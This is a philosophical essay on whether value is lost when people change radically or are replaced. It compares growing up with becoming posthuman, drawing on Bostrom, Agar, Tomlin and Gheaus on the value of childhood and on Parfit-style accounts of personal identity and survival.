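# Growing Up and Being Replaced: Is Value Lost When People Become Something Very Different?

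## What could be lost when people change

Over a long enough time, people may change so much, or be replaced by minds so different, that little of present human life remains. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be a loss. Much of the disagreement concerns radical enhancement, which means improving important abilities far beyond what is now possible for human beings. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind, welcome such enhancement. One argument for their view is that every adult has left behind most of what a small child cares about, and hardly anyone calls that a misfortune, so an equally deep change later need not be one either. Critics such as the philosopher Nicholas Agar reply that the two changes are less alike than they seem.

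"Loss" can mean several things here, and the comparison with childhood supports some conclusions about it much better than others.

### Four cases

Here are four changes, starting with the most familiar. In the first, a girl of four grows into a woman of forty. In the second, an adult alive today becomes posthuman over two centuries, first gaining better health, then a better memory and quicker understanding, and finally thoughts and feelings that nobody can have now. In the third, a population changes over ten generations, with each set of parents having children slightly unlike themselves, until the descendants differ from their ancestors as much as the posthuman differs from the original adult. In the fourth, a population dies out and is succeeded by a different kind of mind, which it may have made or which may simply have come after it.

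| Case | Who survives | Who chooses | Who raises whom | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing up | The child, on most views | Nobody | Adults raise the child | The same living body, some memories, some traits |
| The long life | The adult, perhaps | The adult, one step at a time | Nobody, for whoever goes first | Possibly most memories, ties and projects |
| Ten generations | No individual, but the line of descent | Parents, for their own children | Each generation raises the next | Language and customs, in part |
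| The heirs | Nobody | The old population, or no one | The old population may teach the new, or be gone | Whatever the heirs take over |

The columns on choice and upbringing matter more than they may seem to. Nobody asks a four-year-old whether she wants to grow up, but she has the support of people who already have. A long-lived adult can consent to every step but has nobody to ask what the later steps are like. Agar emphasizes this problem in his book *Truly Human Enhancement*. *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Danaher, 2014) explains his argument that an adult waiting to become posthuman is like a child without guardians, because no posthuman parents exist. Danaher replies that once one person had become posthuman, there would be someone to guide the others. That seems right for those who come later, but the first person would still have no guide.

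The population that changes over ten generations avoids the difficulty in a different way. Danaher points out that children born with altered genes could be posthuman from birth, so they would never have to wonder what a later, enhanced self will think of their plans. They would also have parents, although those parents would be less capable than the children they were raising, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

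### Some definitions

Writers use "posthuman" in very different senses. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, applies it to any being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human can reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are healthspan (the ability to stay fully healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. A woman in full vigour at 170 would therefore count as posthuman even if her cognitive and emotional capacities were ordinary.

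Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, reports a stronger usage of "posthuman", for a being that differs so radically from present people in body, mind and feeling that it is no longer unambiguously human. This definition partly settles whether anything is lost, because something human has to go before the word applies. Bostrom's definition leaves that question open and is the better one to use in this argument.

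A mode of being, in Bostrom's sense, is a set of capacities and other general conditions of life. A toddler's mode of being includes quick learning, a short attention span and complete dependence on other people. Bostrom says a mode of being is good in the same way that money is. People do better with money than without it in a wide range of circumstances, even though it can get its owner robbed and murdered.

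Well-being is how well a life goes for the one living it. Friendship adds to most people's well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry contrasts well-being with the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. If a universe containing only that painting would be better than an empty one, even with nobody there to look, its extra value is impersonal, meaning it makes the world better without being better for anyone.

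Numerical identity also differs from narrative identity. The baby in an old photograph and the old man holding it are numerically identical, meaning they are the same individual, however little they have in common. Narrative identity is a person's sense of who they are, held together by the story they can tell of their life. A soldier who comes home and cannot connect the man who left with the man who returned has lost some of his narrative identity, but he is still the same individual, so the army is right to keep paying his pension. Narrative identity depends on numerical identity, but not the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) entry, somebody has to persist through a series of experiences before anyone can gather them into the story of one life. Philosophers still disagree about whether that persistence consists in a living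 body or a chain of psychological links.

### Individuals, goods and values

A change might destroy an individual, a good that belongs to one form of life, or the values people lived by. The four cases show how these losses differ.

A girl who grows up continues to exist, but she loses some of the goods of childhood. In *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, Gheaus (2015) lists what people lose on average: agility, much of a child's mental plasticity, imagination and curiosity, and a vividness of perception in which the senses sometimes run together. She adds a freedom that the philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall described. Children don't have to make certain decisions with long-term consequences, so a child can take up a best friend or a grand ambition and drop it within days. Gheaus thinks adults can still enjoy such goods, but not to the same extent, because they have different brains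 and have to earn a living. In that sense, a good can be special to a form of life. The girl's values may survive these losses. If she was tender with animals at four, she may still be so at forty, even though she has lost the free time she had as a child.

A person can lose her values even if she survives and keeps the goods she valued. Suppose that the long-lived adult keeps her memories, her husband and her library, along with her full capacity for love and for reading. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar imagines a cognitively enhanced judge who looks back on the love of a spouse, or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen, and finds these things worthless, or valuable only so far as they serve posthuman ends. If the adult turns into that judge, she still has all her books but no longer cares about them. Bostrom is more hopeful, and suggests that somebody who has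 learnt to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. He may be right about most people, but a single exception would be enough to show that values can be lost in this way.

Over ten generations, a population can change and lose nothing except its original members. Suppose only health changes, so that the descendants live to 300 but otherwise marry, work and bring up children much as their ancestors did. Everyone who was alive at the start has died, but they would have died without the change too, so it would be odd to count their deaths against it.

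With the heirs, the individuals are gone, and the goods of a life with a body and a childhood probably are too. The old population's values might still survive, since a mind that was never a child could hate cruelty because the people before it did. But the heirs could also be indifferent to everything those people cared about, in which case nothing on the list would remain.

### Gone, worse off, or a worse world

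We can know what was lost when someone changed without knowing how bad the loss is. People who mourn a change may mean that something valuable is gone, that the person who changed is worse off, or that the world is worse, and they easily shift from one of these claims to another.

In Lewis Carroll's poem "Solitude", which Danaher quotes, the speaker offers all the wealth of a lifetime "To be once more a little child, / For one bright summer's day." Something valuable is certainly gone. But the speaker asks only for a day, and it would be strange to read the lines as a wish never to have grown up, let alone as a complaint that the world is poorer for its adults. Gheaus, who thinks more highly of childhood than most philosophers do, describes growing up as a passage from one intrinsically valuable kind of human being to another, which may be neither progress nor regress in every way. So something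 valuable can be gone when a person grows up, even if the person has no reason to wish they had stayed a child and the world is no poorer for the change.

Whether a change leaves someone worse off depends on what would have happened otherwise, and comparing her with her earlier self is often a mistake. The woman of forty may enjoy her days less than she did at four, but that does not make growing up bad for her, because the alternative was to remain a child at forty, and few would call that the better life. Tomlin (2018), in *The Value of Childhood*, adds that a childhood may differ in value for the child, for the later adult and for the life as a whole. Some philosophers think, for instance, that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well and declines. On that view, a stage that is bad to live through can still make the whole life better. For the long-lived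 adult, the alternative may be death, since radical enhancement, as Danaher observes, might be the only way of avoiding it. In that case, the woman who stops caring for Austen at 130 would have lost Austen sooner without enhancement, because she would have died several decades earlier.

The effect on the world is separate from the effect on the person who changes. To test the value of childhood, philosophers have imagined a pill that shortens it by speeding up a child's development. Tomlin argues that we should ask whether we would give a child the pill for the child's own good, not simply whether we would give it, because adults have their own reasons for wanting children around. Many adults want to be parents, and a world without children would be duller. The pill might therefore benefit a child but leave other people worse off.

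The heirs show the opposite pattern. Suppose every member of the old population lives a long and contented life, and they are succeeded by dull minds whose lives are only just worth living. The old population had everything it would have had anyway. The heirs would not otherwise have existed, and the human descendants who might have lived instead never exist to miss anything. It is hard to find anyone who is worse off, yet many people would say that the world had become worse. If they are right, that judgement must rest on impersonal value.

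Some philosophers doubt that the two judgements are distinct. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that when I call a pleasure "good for me" I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that my getting it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluation anyone might want to make. One could instead keep "good for", drop plain "good", and speak separately of reasons for action. Someone who did this could not call the world of the dull heirs worse, but could still hold that people had a reason to prevent it. Abma, in *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter*, finds the conceptual arguments on this question illuminating but so far indecisive, and suggests working from considered judgements about what has value. On that approach, anyone who is sure that the heirs' arrival made things worse, and equally sure that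 it harmed nobody, has some reason to keep both notions.

### Being posthuman and becoming posthuman

Bostrom defends two separate theses. One is about being posthuman. He thinks that at least some of the lives open to posthumans would be excellent, though others would be as wretched as some human lives are. The other is about becoming posthuman, which he thinks could be very good for us. By this he means that for most people now alive, there is some posthuman mode of being that could be good for them to reach.

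Bostrom offers separate support for the thesis about being posthuman. People already go to great trouble to stay healthy and sharpen their minds, and his impression, which he admits is anecdotal, is that musically gifted people are more eager than others to become more musical. He also compares humanity to a tribe living in a valley. A sage comes down from the ridge and tells the villagers about plains, forests and a sea. Assuming that the best possible lives all lie within present human capacities would be as rash as the villagers assuming that their valley holds everything worth having.

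None of this shows that a villager would do well to leave. In Bostrom's example, Joe Bloggs may agree, by his own standards, that Joseph Haydn's life is better than his, but it does not follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs. He would have to lose his memories, goals and personality, and might cease to exist. He may also have commitments to Mrs Bloggs that a transformed Bloggs could not keep. And perhaps what is good for a creature depends on the kind of life it already leads, so that becoming posthuman would benefit a human no more than becoming a rhododendron would benefit a clover.

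Bostrom has an answer to each of these worries. A person could become posthuman and keep the memories and goals that Bloggs would have to give up; most people's commitments would survive the change; and people, unlike plants, can take an interest in becoming something else. The answers clear obstacles away. They do not supply an example of somebody who changed about as deeply as a posthuman would and was no worse off for it, and this is why the thesis about becoming posthuman needs the child. Bostrom also mentions migration, career change and religious conversion, but a migrant arrives with much the same capacities as he had when he left. (Children come into his case for the other thesis too, where he notes how hard it is for a child to see what the fuss over romantic love is about. There the comparison concerns the limits of imagination, and nobody has to turn into anything.)

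Vaccari (2019) argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that people can judge a posthuman life to be better only if they can picture it as continuous with what they value now. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can agree to it because they already like risk or flying, but on his view nobody can agree in this way to values that seem alien to them. If Vaccari is right, people who lose their values also lose the standpoint from which the change looked like an improvement. Children are the natural counterexample, since they could not have endorsed most adult concerns in advance either, yet few people conclude that growing up was bad for them.

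Both of Bostrom's theses are about well-being. He expressly leaves aside what a life contributes to other people or to the world, so both theses could be true and the change might still make the world worse. The thesis about becoming posthuman also requires someone who is human at the start and posthuman at the end. There is such a person in the case of the long life, but not in the cases of the ten generations and the heirs. Bostrom's list of possible objections puts humans who transform themselves under the same heading as humans who bring new posthuman beings into existence, but a child who grows up has only transformed herself.

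## Is it better for a child to become an adult?

The comparison between growing up and becoming posthuman starts from the premise, which hardly anyone argues for, that growing up is no misfortune for the child. This could mean that growing up makes children better off, or only that it leaves them no worse off, and the difference matters when we turn to posthumans. Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, tests the premise with two invented cases.

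Erin takes pills that stop her from growing up. At 55 she still has the body and mind of a child, and the people around her look after her well. Dane takes pills that speed up his development, and at six he is a grown man in body and mind. Tomlin's reaction is that the pills have harmed them both, and many readers will share it.

It is hard to see how Erin and Dane could both be worse off. Tomlin points out that Erin is the lucky one if childhood is the better stage of life, and Dane is if adulthood is. If the two stages are equally good, neither pill should trouble us. So either one of the reactions is mistaken, or the comparison behind them is flawed.

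Part of the discomfort comes from how isolated Erin and Dane would be. Erin's friends keep growing up and leaving her behind, and Dane has no proper childhood to talk about with other men. Tomlin therefore imagines giving the pills to a whole generation at once. He then feels less sympathy for Dane, and wonders whether very short childhoods would be sadder for parents than for anyone else.

He also notes that being a child combines having a child's body and mind with being new to the world. Small children are often ill because their immune systems have been exposed to few viruses, and some of their excitement also comes from being new. A grown woman who arrived on earth yesterday would have the colds and the excitement too. So if Dane seems to have missed something, it may be novelty, which an adult could also have.

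### Saplings and fruit

On what Tomlin calls the Sapling View, a child is a lesser version of an adult, as a sapling is a smaller, weaker version of a tree. Erin's case supports this view. The philosopher Loren Lomasky, who thinks that the pursuit of projects is central to being a person, wrote that remaining a child for one's whole existence would be "a personal misfortune of the utmost gravity". *The Philosophy of Childhood*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the Sapling View to Aristotle and notes that many adults who have never read him still see a child as an immature specimen whose nature is to develop into a normal adult. Frances Kamm, whom Gheaus quotes, concluded that if science ever lets people bypass infancy, we may feel sorry for those who go through it.

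The Fruit View is the opposite. Fruit gets worse with age, and on this view so do people. Dane's case supports it, since he seems to have lost years of something good. Few philosophers would defend the view outright, but several think that childhood has goods of its own which the Sapling View overlooks. Brennan, in *The Intrinsic Goods of Childhood*, suggests play, trust and time as goods that only children may be able to have. She considers three objections: that adults can have them too, that they are good only as means to something else, and that they are not always good. (A child's trust in a cruel parent would be an example of the last.)

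To explain why adults might lose some of these goods, Gheaus draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that a developed prefrontal cortex helps adults finish tasks by shutting out whatever is irrelevant, but that the same control hinders free imagination and general learning. Young children lack this control, so they learn fast and ask questions such as what the big bang was in. Gheaus thinks that people who don't become philosophers or artists, which is most people, were probably better at raising philosophical questions and making beautiful things when they were small. She also values a child's experiments with interests and friendships for their own sake. Similarly, someone who tried several jobs before settling on one may have had a fuller working life, even if the early jobs taught her nothing about what she wanted.

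But Gheaus doesn't conclude that childhood is better. She compares choosing between childhood and adulthood to choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming an artist, where each life gives access to different goods and neither choice is irrational. She thinks that unless one stage of life is much more valuable than the other, taking a pill for instant adulthood could be just as reasonable as staying a child forever, provided there would always be adults to care for the child. In the real world parents grow old, which is one reason children should grow up.

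Tomlin replies that a fair comparison must also count what is bad about childhood, and that much about it is bad by adult standards. Most importantly, children are dominated, because other people decide what they eat, where they live and when they go to bed. This control is usually justified and often good for them overall. But an adult can get the benefits of a sensible bedtime by choosing one, and Tomlin thinks that needing someone else's control to get them makes a life worse in that respect. Children are still dominated when the law restrains their parents, because they have no say in making the law. If Britain ruled France in the interests of the French, under the supervision of the British Parliament, we would still say that the French were dominated.

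In *Being children*, Cassidy, Conrad and colleagues (2017) read a story about a pill that instantly turns children into adults to groups of children aged four to ten in seven countries, and asked whether they would take it. Most disliked the idea of work, and a Portuguese boy said that he didn't enjoy having troubles. The main attraction of adulthood was being able to buy things, such as a good house or a cat. But one Brazilian child wanted to be an adult because his whole family beat him and nobody would beat a grown-up. A short classroom discussion can't establish what is good for children, but his answer shows how much a child's well-being depends on a few adults whom the child didn't choose.

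Tomlin also doubts that children are especially happy. They are often delighted, but young children also regularly sob uncontrollably, and very little can set them off. He gives the example of a boy who wept because his parents correctly told him that his dinosaur was blue. Gheaus answers that adults have simply learnt to hide their misery. Tomlin grants that this is partly right, but if children show every feeling more readily, their joy may also be less exceptional than it looks. The evidence about happiness seems too weak to settle this. Domination is the stronger consideration, and if it is as bad for a four-year-old as for a forty-year-old, a talent for make-believe will hardly make up for it. Tomlin concludes that if we judge children and adults by the same standard, the Sapling View is right, and Dane is better off for his pills.

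### A life with both

The Diversity View would let us keep both reactions. It holds that a life is better for containing both a childhood and an adulthood of decent length, so Erin lacks one part of a good life and Dane lacks most of another. Tomlin feels that five years of childhood would be too few and twenty-five too many. He finds the view attractive, but suspects that its appeal comes from a bias towards whatever is normal. Many natural things, such as disease and pain, are bad for people, so it would be remarkably lucky if the natural length of childhood were ideal.

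To check for this bias, Tomlin uses the Reversal Test, which asks people who oppose a change whether they would welcome the opposite change. If people normally spent their whole lives as adults, would we give them a pill that left them with the physical and mental capacities of children for their last ten years or more? We already spend billions fighting illnesses that do something like this. He asks why the same limited abilities should be good for us early in life if they are tragic at the end.

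But Tomlin himself later gives part of an answer. A child's abilities are growing, while those of the old person on the pill would be shrinking, and she would lose things she had spent decades caring about. A closer reversal would offer people who normally begin as adults the chance to begin as children instead, and it isn't obvious that they should refuse. The test leaves defenders of the Diversity View with something to explain, but it doesn't refute their view.

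Tomlin's survey of the debate discusses an explanation from Daniel Weinstock that doesn't rely on luck. Weinstock thinks childhood is a predicament that people have to go through to have values of their own. On this view, both Erin and Dane are harmed. Erin never gets out of the predicament, and Dane never formed his own principles, so the ones he reasons with must have come from outside, perhaps from the pill. The weak point is again that being a child is different from being new to the world. Perhaps somebody who arrived fully grown, with no settled values, could form their own with an adult's mind.

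### Caterpillars and butterflies

So far, the same theory of well-being has applied to both children and adults. Many people will have wanted to object when Tomlin called toddlers dominated. They might say that freedom from control is good only for someone able to use it, so a two-year-old loses nothing when her father decides on supper. Tomlin agrees, but he thinks that anyone who says this has given up the shared theory, because freedom from control is then a basic part of an adult's well-being but no part of a small child's.

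On the Caterpillar View, children and adults are different kinds of being with different goods. Tomlin stipulates that a butterfly is a different sort of creature from a caterpillar, not an improved one. The butterfly is still the same individual as the caterpillar, just as an adult is the same individual as the child they used to be. The view requires that what is ultimately good for children differ from what is ultimately good for adults. If children need control and adults need freedom only because these make them happy, and happiness is the ultimate good for both, then the same account of well-being applies to both.

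Tomlin uses a thought experiment by Roger Crisp, in which an angel offers a soul waiting to be born a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, with his music, success, cheerfulness and field sports. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like that of people "floating very drunk in a warm bath". Most people would advise the soul to choose Haydn's life. Tomlin says that this comparison makes sense only because the same soul could live either life; without the soul, there is nobody for whom Haydn's life could be better than the oyster's. Tomlin therefore rejects John Stuart Mill's claim that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig.

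From this Tomlin draws the Survival Condition: we can judge that a new life would be better for someone only if that person could survive the change and live it. If they could not, bringing about the new life is equivalent to bringing about their death. The end of the old life may be bad for them, but the quality of the new one is irrelevant because it belongs to somebody else. Children seem to meet this condition, at least if they grow up at the usual speed. He allows that Dane might not survive so abrupt a change, in which case the pills harmed him by ending his existence.

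The Type of Being Condition goes further, and it has two parts:

- A change can be better or worse for someone only if it does not make a fundamentally different account of well-being apply to them.
- One possible future can be better for someone than another only if the same account of well-being would apply to them in both.

For Tomlin, whether two beings differ in kind depends only on whether different fundamental accounts of well-being apply to them, not on their biology. If happiness were the only good for every creature, pigs, toddlers and composers would all be of one kind.

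A small calculation, which is not Tomlin's, shows why a change of account causes trouble. Suppose that only play and autonomy matter, and that we can score each out of ten. For a small child play counts for 0.9 and autonomy for 0.1, while for an adult the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A child with 9 for play and 1 for autonomy then scores

$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 8.2$$

by the child's standard, but only 2.6 by the adult's. An adult with 3 for play and 8 for autonomy scores 7.0 by the adult's standard and 3.5 by the child's. Each does better by their own standard and badly by the other's.

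A score of 8.2 for the child and 7.0 for the adult doesn't show that the child is better off, because nothing fixes the size of the units. If we doubled both of the adult weights, every comparison between two adult lives would stay the same, but the adult would score 14 to the child's 8.2. To say which is better off, we would need a further standard that covers both, and on the Caterpillar View there isn't one.

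Growing up, considered as a change from one kind of being into another, neither benefits nor harms the child. The pills neither harm nor benefit Erin and Dane, unless having their wishes respected is part of what is good for them and the change went against those wishes. Erin's life can still go well or badly as a child's life, but it can't go better or worse for her than the adult life she might have had instead.

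In his survey, Tomlin raises a problem with timing for the Caterpillar View. Children don't switch overnight from one account of well-being to another. He suggests thinking of the goods as channels on a mixing desk, which someone adjusts slowly throughout a life. Physical pleasure might be set high for a baby and autonomy at zero; by thirteen, autonomy would be higher and unstructured play lower. This is more believable than a sudden switch. But if every small adjustment produces a new account, and we can't compare lives across accounts, we can't even say whether a girl was better off at eight than at seven. This is a reason to suspect that the ban on comparison is too strict.

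### What the four views imply for posthumans

Tomlin is writing about children, but each of his four views can be extended to posthumans.

Tomlin's reasons for ranking adults above children don't simply carry over to ranking posthumans above human adults, although the Sapling View seems to support transhumanism, since posthumans might stand to us as trees stand to saplings. An adult in a free country already runs her own life, so becoming posthuman wouldn't free her from the control children live under. She might become calmer and stop losing sleep over parking spaces, which would be a gain by the same standard. How much she gained would depend on how badly human adults do now, which we can't measure by comparing them with children. If posthumans came to make all the important decisions, people who stayed human might be dominated again, though because of posthumans' power rather than any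 defect in being human.

Even on the Fruit View, a further step away from childhood need not be a further decline. The goods that Gheaus describes depend on capacities such as quick learning and an open imagination, which enhancement might restore. A posthuman with a four-year-old's plasticity and a scholar's knowledge would have recovered some of what adults lose. Someone with entirely new senses might even experience the world as new again, as a child does.

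The Diversity View could favour a posthuman stage for variety, provided that it came after a childhood and an adulthood of reasonable length. By that reasoning, people who were posthuman from birth would miss something. However, this requires the extra assumption that a third stage would improve the whole life, which doesn't follow from the fact that childhood and adulthood go well together.

The Caterpillar View changes the argument most. If a different account of well-being applies to posthumans, it cannot be true that becoming posthuman would make us better or worse off. Bostrom's thesis about becoming posthuman then fails for posthumans of this sort, and so does the complaint that the change would be bad for us. A cautious version of the argument from childhood survives. Neither growing up nor becoming posthuman would be a misfortune, but only because neither can make someone better or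 worse off, which gives transhumanists little encouragement.

The Type of Being Condition matters only when the basic goods change, for instance if friendship no longer contributed to how well a posthuman's life went. The healthy woman of 170 is posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but there is no reason to think that a new account of well-being applies to her, since she has more of what was already good. Much the same may be true of someone whose memory has improved tenfold. The condition therefore weakens Bostrom's case most for the posthumans who differ most from us, which is where he most needs the comparison with children.

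### Is the condition too strong?

According to the Type of Being Condition, if a contented woman survived becoming a new kind of being, but her existence was then wretched by the standards proper to that kind, the change would not be worse for her. That is very hard to accept, and nearly anyone in her position would refuse the change for her own sake.

Tomlin later wondered whether he had overstated the problem. He had assumed that two things can't be compared if they are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Many philosophers deny this. People will say that a great symphony is better than a bad sandwich, without having a unit for both. If these philosophers are right, we may be able to say that a wretched posthuman life would be worse for someone than a good human one, and perhaps the reverse, even though we can't rank two lives that both go well by their own standards.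 Tomlin notes that we would then need a new notion of harm, one that doesn't measure a person by the same standard before and after. He still sees no way for Erin and Dane both to be harmed.

Dementia is a more familiar test case. An adult who loses her memory and judgement may come to have needs and pleasures much like those of a small child. If the account of well-being for children now applies to her, the Type of Being Condition implies that her decline wasn't bad for her. Sarah Hannan objects that some of what we find bad about old age closely resembles childhood, so we may be unable to call those things bad if each stage of life has its own account of well-being.

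Tomlin makes three replies. In extreme cases of dementia the person may not survive, and then the disease is bad for her because it ends her existence. We can also have reasons to fight dementia that don't depend on its being bad for the patient. Finally, perhaps children and adults need different accounts of well-being, but healthy adults and those who have deteriorated share one. He admits that he has no principle for deciding who needs a separate account, and says that if healthy and deteriorated adults do need different ones, we must either abandon his view or accept the implication.

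The last of these replies matters most, and it is hard to defend. Tomlin thinks that adults have a stake in freedom because of capacities that children lack. Somebody with advanced dementia also lacks many of these capacities, so dividing people by their present capacities would put her with the children. Dividing them by their history would work better. One might say that adult standards still apply to her because she once governed her own life. But the same reasoning would help those who think that becoming posthuman could be a loss. Unlike a being that was posthuman from birth, a posthuman who was once human has a human history. Human standards might therefore still apply to her, and the love of Austen that she outgrew could still count as something she is worse off without.

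Another way to avoid the Type of Being Condition is to find a higher standard that covers every kind of being, such as being treated in the way appropriate to one's kind. Tomlin replies that this standard is too minimal to rank anything. A well-treated child and a well-treated adult both meet it fully, so we can't use it to show that either is better off. The same would hold for a well-treated human and a well-treated posthuman.

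Moral status, meaning how much consideration a being is owed for its own sake, is a more substantial candidate for a shared measure. Jeff McMahan has argued that it is better to be a higher form of being, with greater inherent worth. Tomlin answers that if status is only one ingredient in how well a life goes, we still can't tell whether a rise in status makes up for changes in the other ingredients. If status outranks everything else, he concedes that children and adults would share a measure after all, and growing up could be good for a child. But using this measure for posthumans would require two beliefs that are hard to accept: that they matter more than we do, and that it is better to be a miserable posthuman than a happy human.

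### Growing as a good in itself

Tomlin thinks that even if staying a child isn't worse than growing up, it would be wrong for parents to keep their children small, because of what it does to the child. He suggests that getting better at things is one of the goods of childhood. On her pills, Erin either learns nothing or keeps learning things and losing them with each dose. Either way, her childhood is bad by the standards of childhood, and we can say so without ranking adulthood higher. The suggestion applies less well to Dane, whose childhood was cut short by an accident but may have been excellent until then.

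A good childhood leads towards adulthood, so a child who grows up isn't leaving her own good behind for someone else's. This is the most useful idea in the debate for comparing growing up with becoming posthuman, because it explains why the change suits a child. Tomlin finds a similar thought in the philosopher Tamar Schapiro's article *What Is a Child?* (1999), although her main subject is authority, not well-being. In a later article, *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro asks why adults may overrule children but not one another. A father can let his two-year-old daughter choose her pyjamas and still forbid the thin ones on a cold night. If he tried that with his wife, she would object that he was treating her like a child.

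Schapiro argues, following Kant, that adults may rule children because a child's choices are not yet fully her own. She rejects the justification that children choose badly, since plenty of adults do too and keep the right to do so. Instinct governs an infant almost completely. As she grows, she begins to step back from her impulses and ask whether they give her good reasons, and from then on she has the task of working out principles on which she can govern herself. Schapiro compares a child, who is not yet herself, to a severely depressed friend who may no longer be herself when she suddenly wants to give up a job she loves. Because the child has already begun to reflect, she has an interest in finishing the task, and adults may rule her only if they help her do it.

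On Schapiro's account, an adult has finished growing up, so human adulthood has no inner pressure of this kind towards anything further. Better reasoning doesn't change that. An adult may need a lawyer to understand a contract, but the decision to sign is still hers. A posthuman who reasoned far better than any human would be like our lawyer, and would have no claim to treat us as children. One might object that most adults never finish growing up. Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development has six stages, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that few adults reach the fifth or sixth. But other psychologists dispute his ranking, and the people who do reach those stages are ordinary human beings, so any pressure here would be towards becoming a wiser adult.

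Tomlin's good of development may also apply to adults, since they too enjoy getting better at things. A woman who takes up the cello at fifty has some of what Erin lacks. But this doesn't give her a reason to become posthuman, because she won't run out of things to learn in a human lifetime. Someone who stayed healthy for a thousand years with an ordinary human mind might eventually reach the limit of what she could learn or understand, and then spend centuries forgetting and relearning the same things. Her position would then begin to resemble Erin's. So a longer healthy life might give someone a reason to become more intelligent that people with eighty years to live don't have.

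## Does the one who grows up survive, and how much does that matter?

Growing up can be good or bad for a child only if the child still exists afterwards. Tomlin built this into his Survival Condition, and he assumed that children who grow at the usual speed meet it. That assumption looks safe, but philosophers give different reasons for it. Some of those reasons don't apply to somebody who becomes posthuman over two centuries.

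### Three accounts of survival

On the simplest account, a person is an organism. The woman of forty is the same person as the girl of four because she is the same living animal, however little of the girl's mind is left. The long-lived adult also survives as long as her body stays alive, however strange her thoughts become, but not if she gives up her body and lets a computer carry on her mental life.

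Another account holds that a person survives as long as her soul does, which allows for almost any change of body or mind. Schneider (2008) observes in *Future Minds* that people who believe in souls need not oppose enhancement, since a soul might stay with a body through radical changes. But nobody knows how to tell whether a soul has stayed, so believers who assume that a growing child keeps her soul would have to guess whether a posthuman had kept hers.

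Transhumanists usually prefer a psychological account, which goes back to John Locke. On this view, a later person is me if her memories, intentions and character come from mine in the right way. Locke's own version relied on memory, so growing up is a problem for it. In 1785 Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If identity depends on memory, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is impossible. Most adults have likewise forgotten being two, though they remember a later age at which they still remembered it.

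The usual repair is to trace identity through a chain of memories. The general is the same person as the boy because he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy. On this view, the girl survives into adulthood, and the long-lived adult survives too, as long as no link in the chain breaks. But the chain can be very long, and the people at its two ends may have nothing in common.

### Links and chains

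Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or two expressions of a lasting trait. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of such links. Parfit (1973) gives the example of a day he can no longer remember. He has no direct memory link to that day, but there may still be continuity of memory if, on each day since then, he could remember the day before.

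An illustration with invented rates shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose that 97% of an adult's direct links to any earlier time last from each year to the next. Then the shares left after 50 and 200 years are

$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.97^{200} \approx 0.002.$$

Each year is strongly linked to the next, so continuity holds throughout, but after two centuries almost none of the original links remain. Children presumably lose links faster. If a girl keeps 80% of her links each year between the ages of four and fourteen, and 97% each year after that, then at forty she has about 5% of the links she had at four.

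| Change | Links that last each year | Links left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| An adult over 50 years | 97% | 22% |
| A girl from four to forty | 80% for ten years, then 97% | 5% |
| An adult over 200 years | 97% | 0.2% |
| An adult with a better memory over 200 years | 99.5% | 37% |

At these rates, an adult would need about a century to drift as far from herself as the girl does in 36 years. After that, she would have changed more than anyone does by growing up. But the result depends heavily on the yearly rate, which enhancement might change. With a good enough memory, a posthuman of 230 could be closer to herself at thirty than any of us is to the child we were. Agar, however, fears that radical enhancement would weaken a person's autobiographical memory. Walter Glannon argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years because the links would fade. Bostrom replies that if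 fading links made a long life undesirable, they would also make it undesirable for a small child to grow up.

Counting links this way treats them all as equal. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, argues in his doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self* (1995), that values and projects count for much more than memories or everyday beliefs. He says that if he woke up with all of Winston Churchill's memories but was still timid and bored by politics, he would not be Churchill. He also describes a computer analyst who leaves the CIA to lobby for changes in schools. The man's days look completely different, but he has changed less than he seems to have, because he is still acting on the fear that American society is becoming corrupt. By this measure, growing up is an even deeper change than the table suggests, because a four-year-old has few lasting projects to carry forward, though her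 temperament may well survive.

More also distinguishes the share of my present traits that my later self will keep from the share of my later self that those traits will make up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone has 1,000 traits, keeps 900 of them and acquires 9,000 new ones. She has kept 90% of her old traits, but they make up only about 9% of what she has become. More would welcome this. A posthuman could change in this way, mostly by gaining traits, whereas the girl who grows up also loses most of the traits she had.

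### Why the links might matter more than identity

Parfit argued that all of this can matter even if the later person really is me, because what we have reason to care about in survival is the psychological relations and not identity itself. His best-known argument concerns a man who divides. McMahan, in *Utilitarianism and Interests*, tells it with identical triplets. One brother's body is fatally injured, while the other two have lost both hemispheres of their brains. A surgeon moves one of the first brother's hemispheres into each of the other bodies, and two people wake up with his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, we would say that he had survived, since people can live with half a brain. But he can't be both of the people who wake up, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be him. So he no longer exists. Yet it would be absurd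 for him to dread the operation as he would dread death, since the only difference from the case in which he survives is that both transplants worked.

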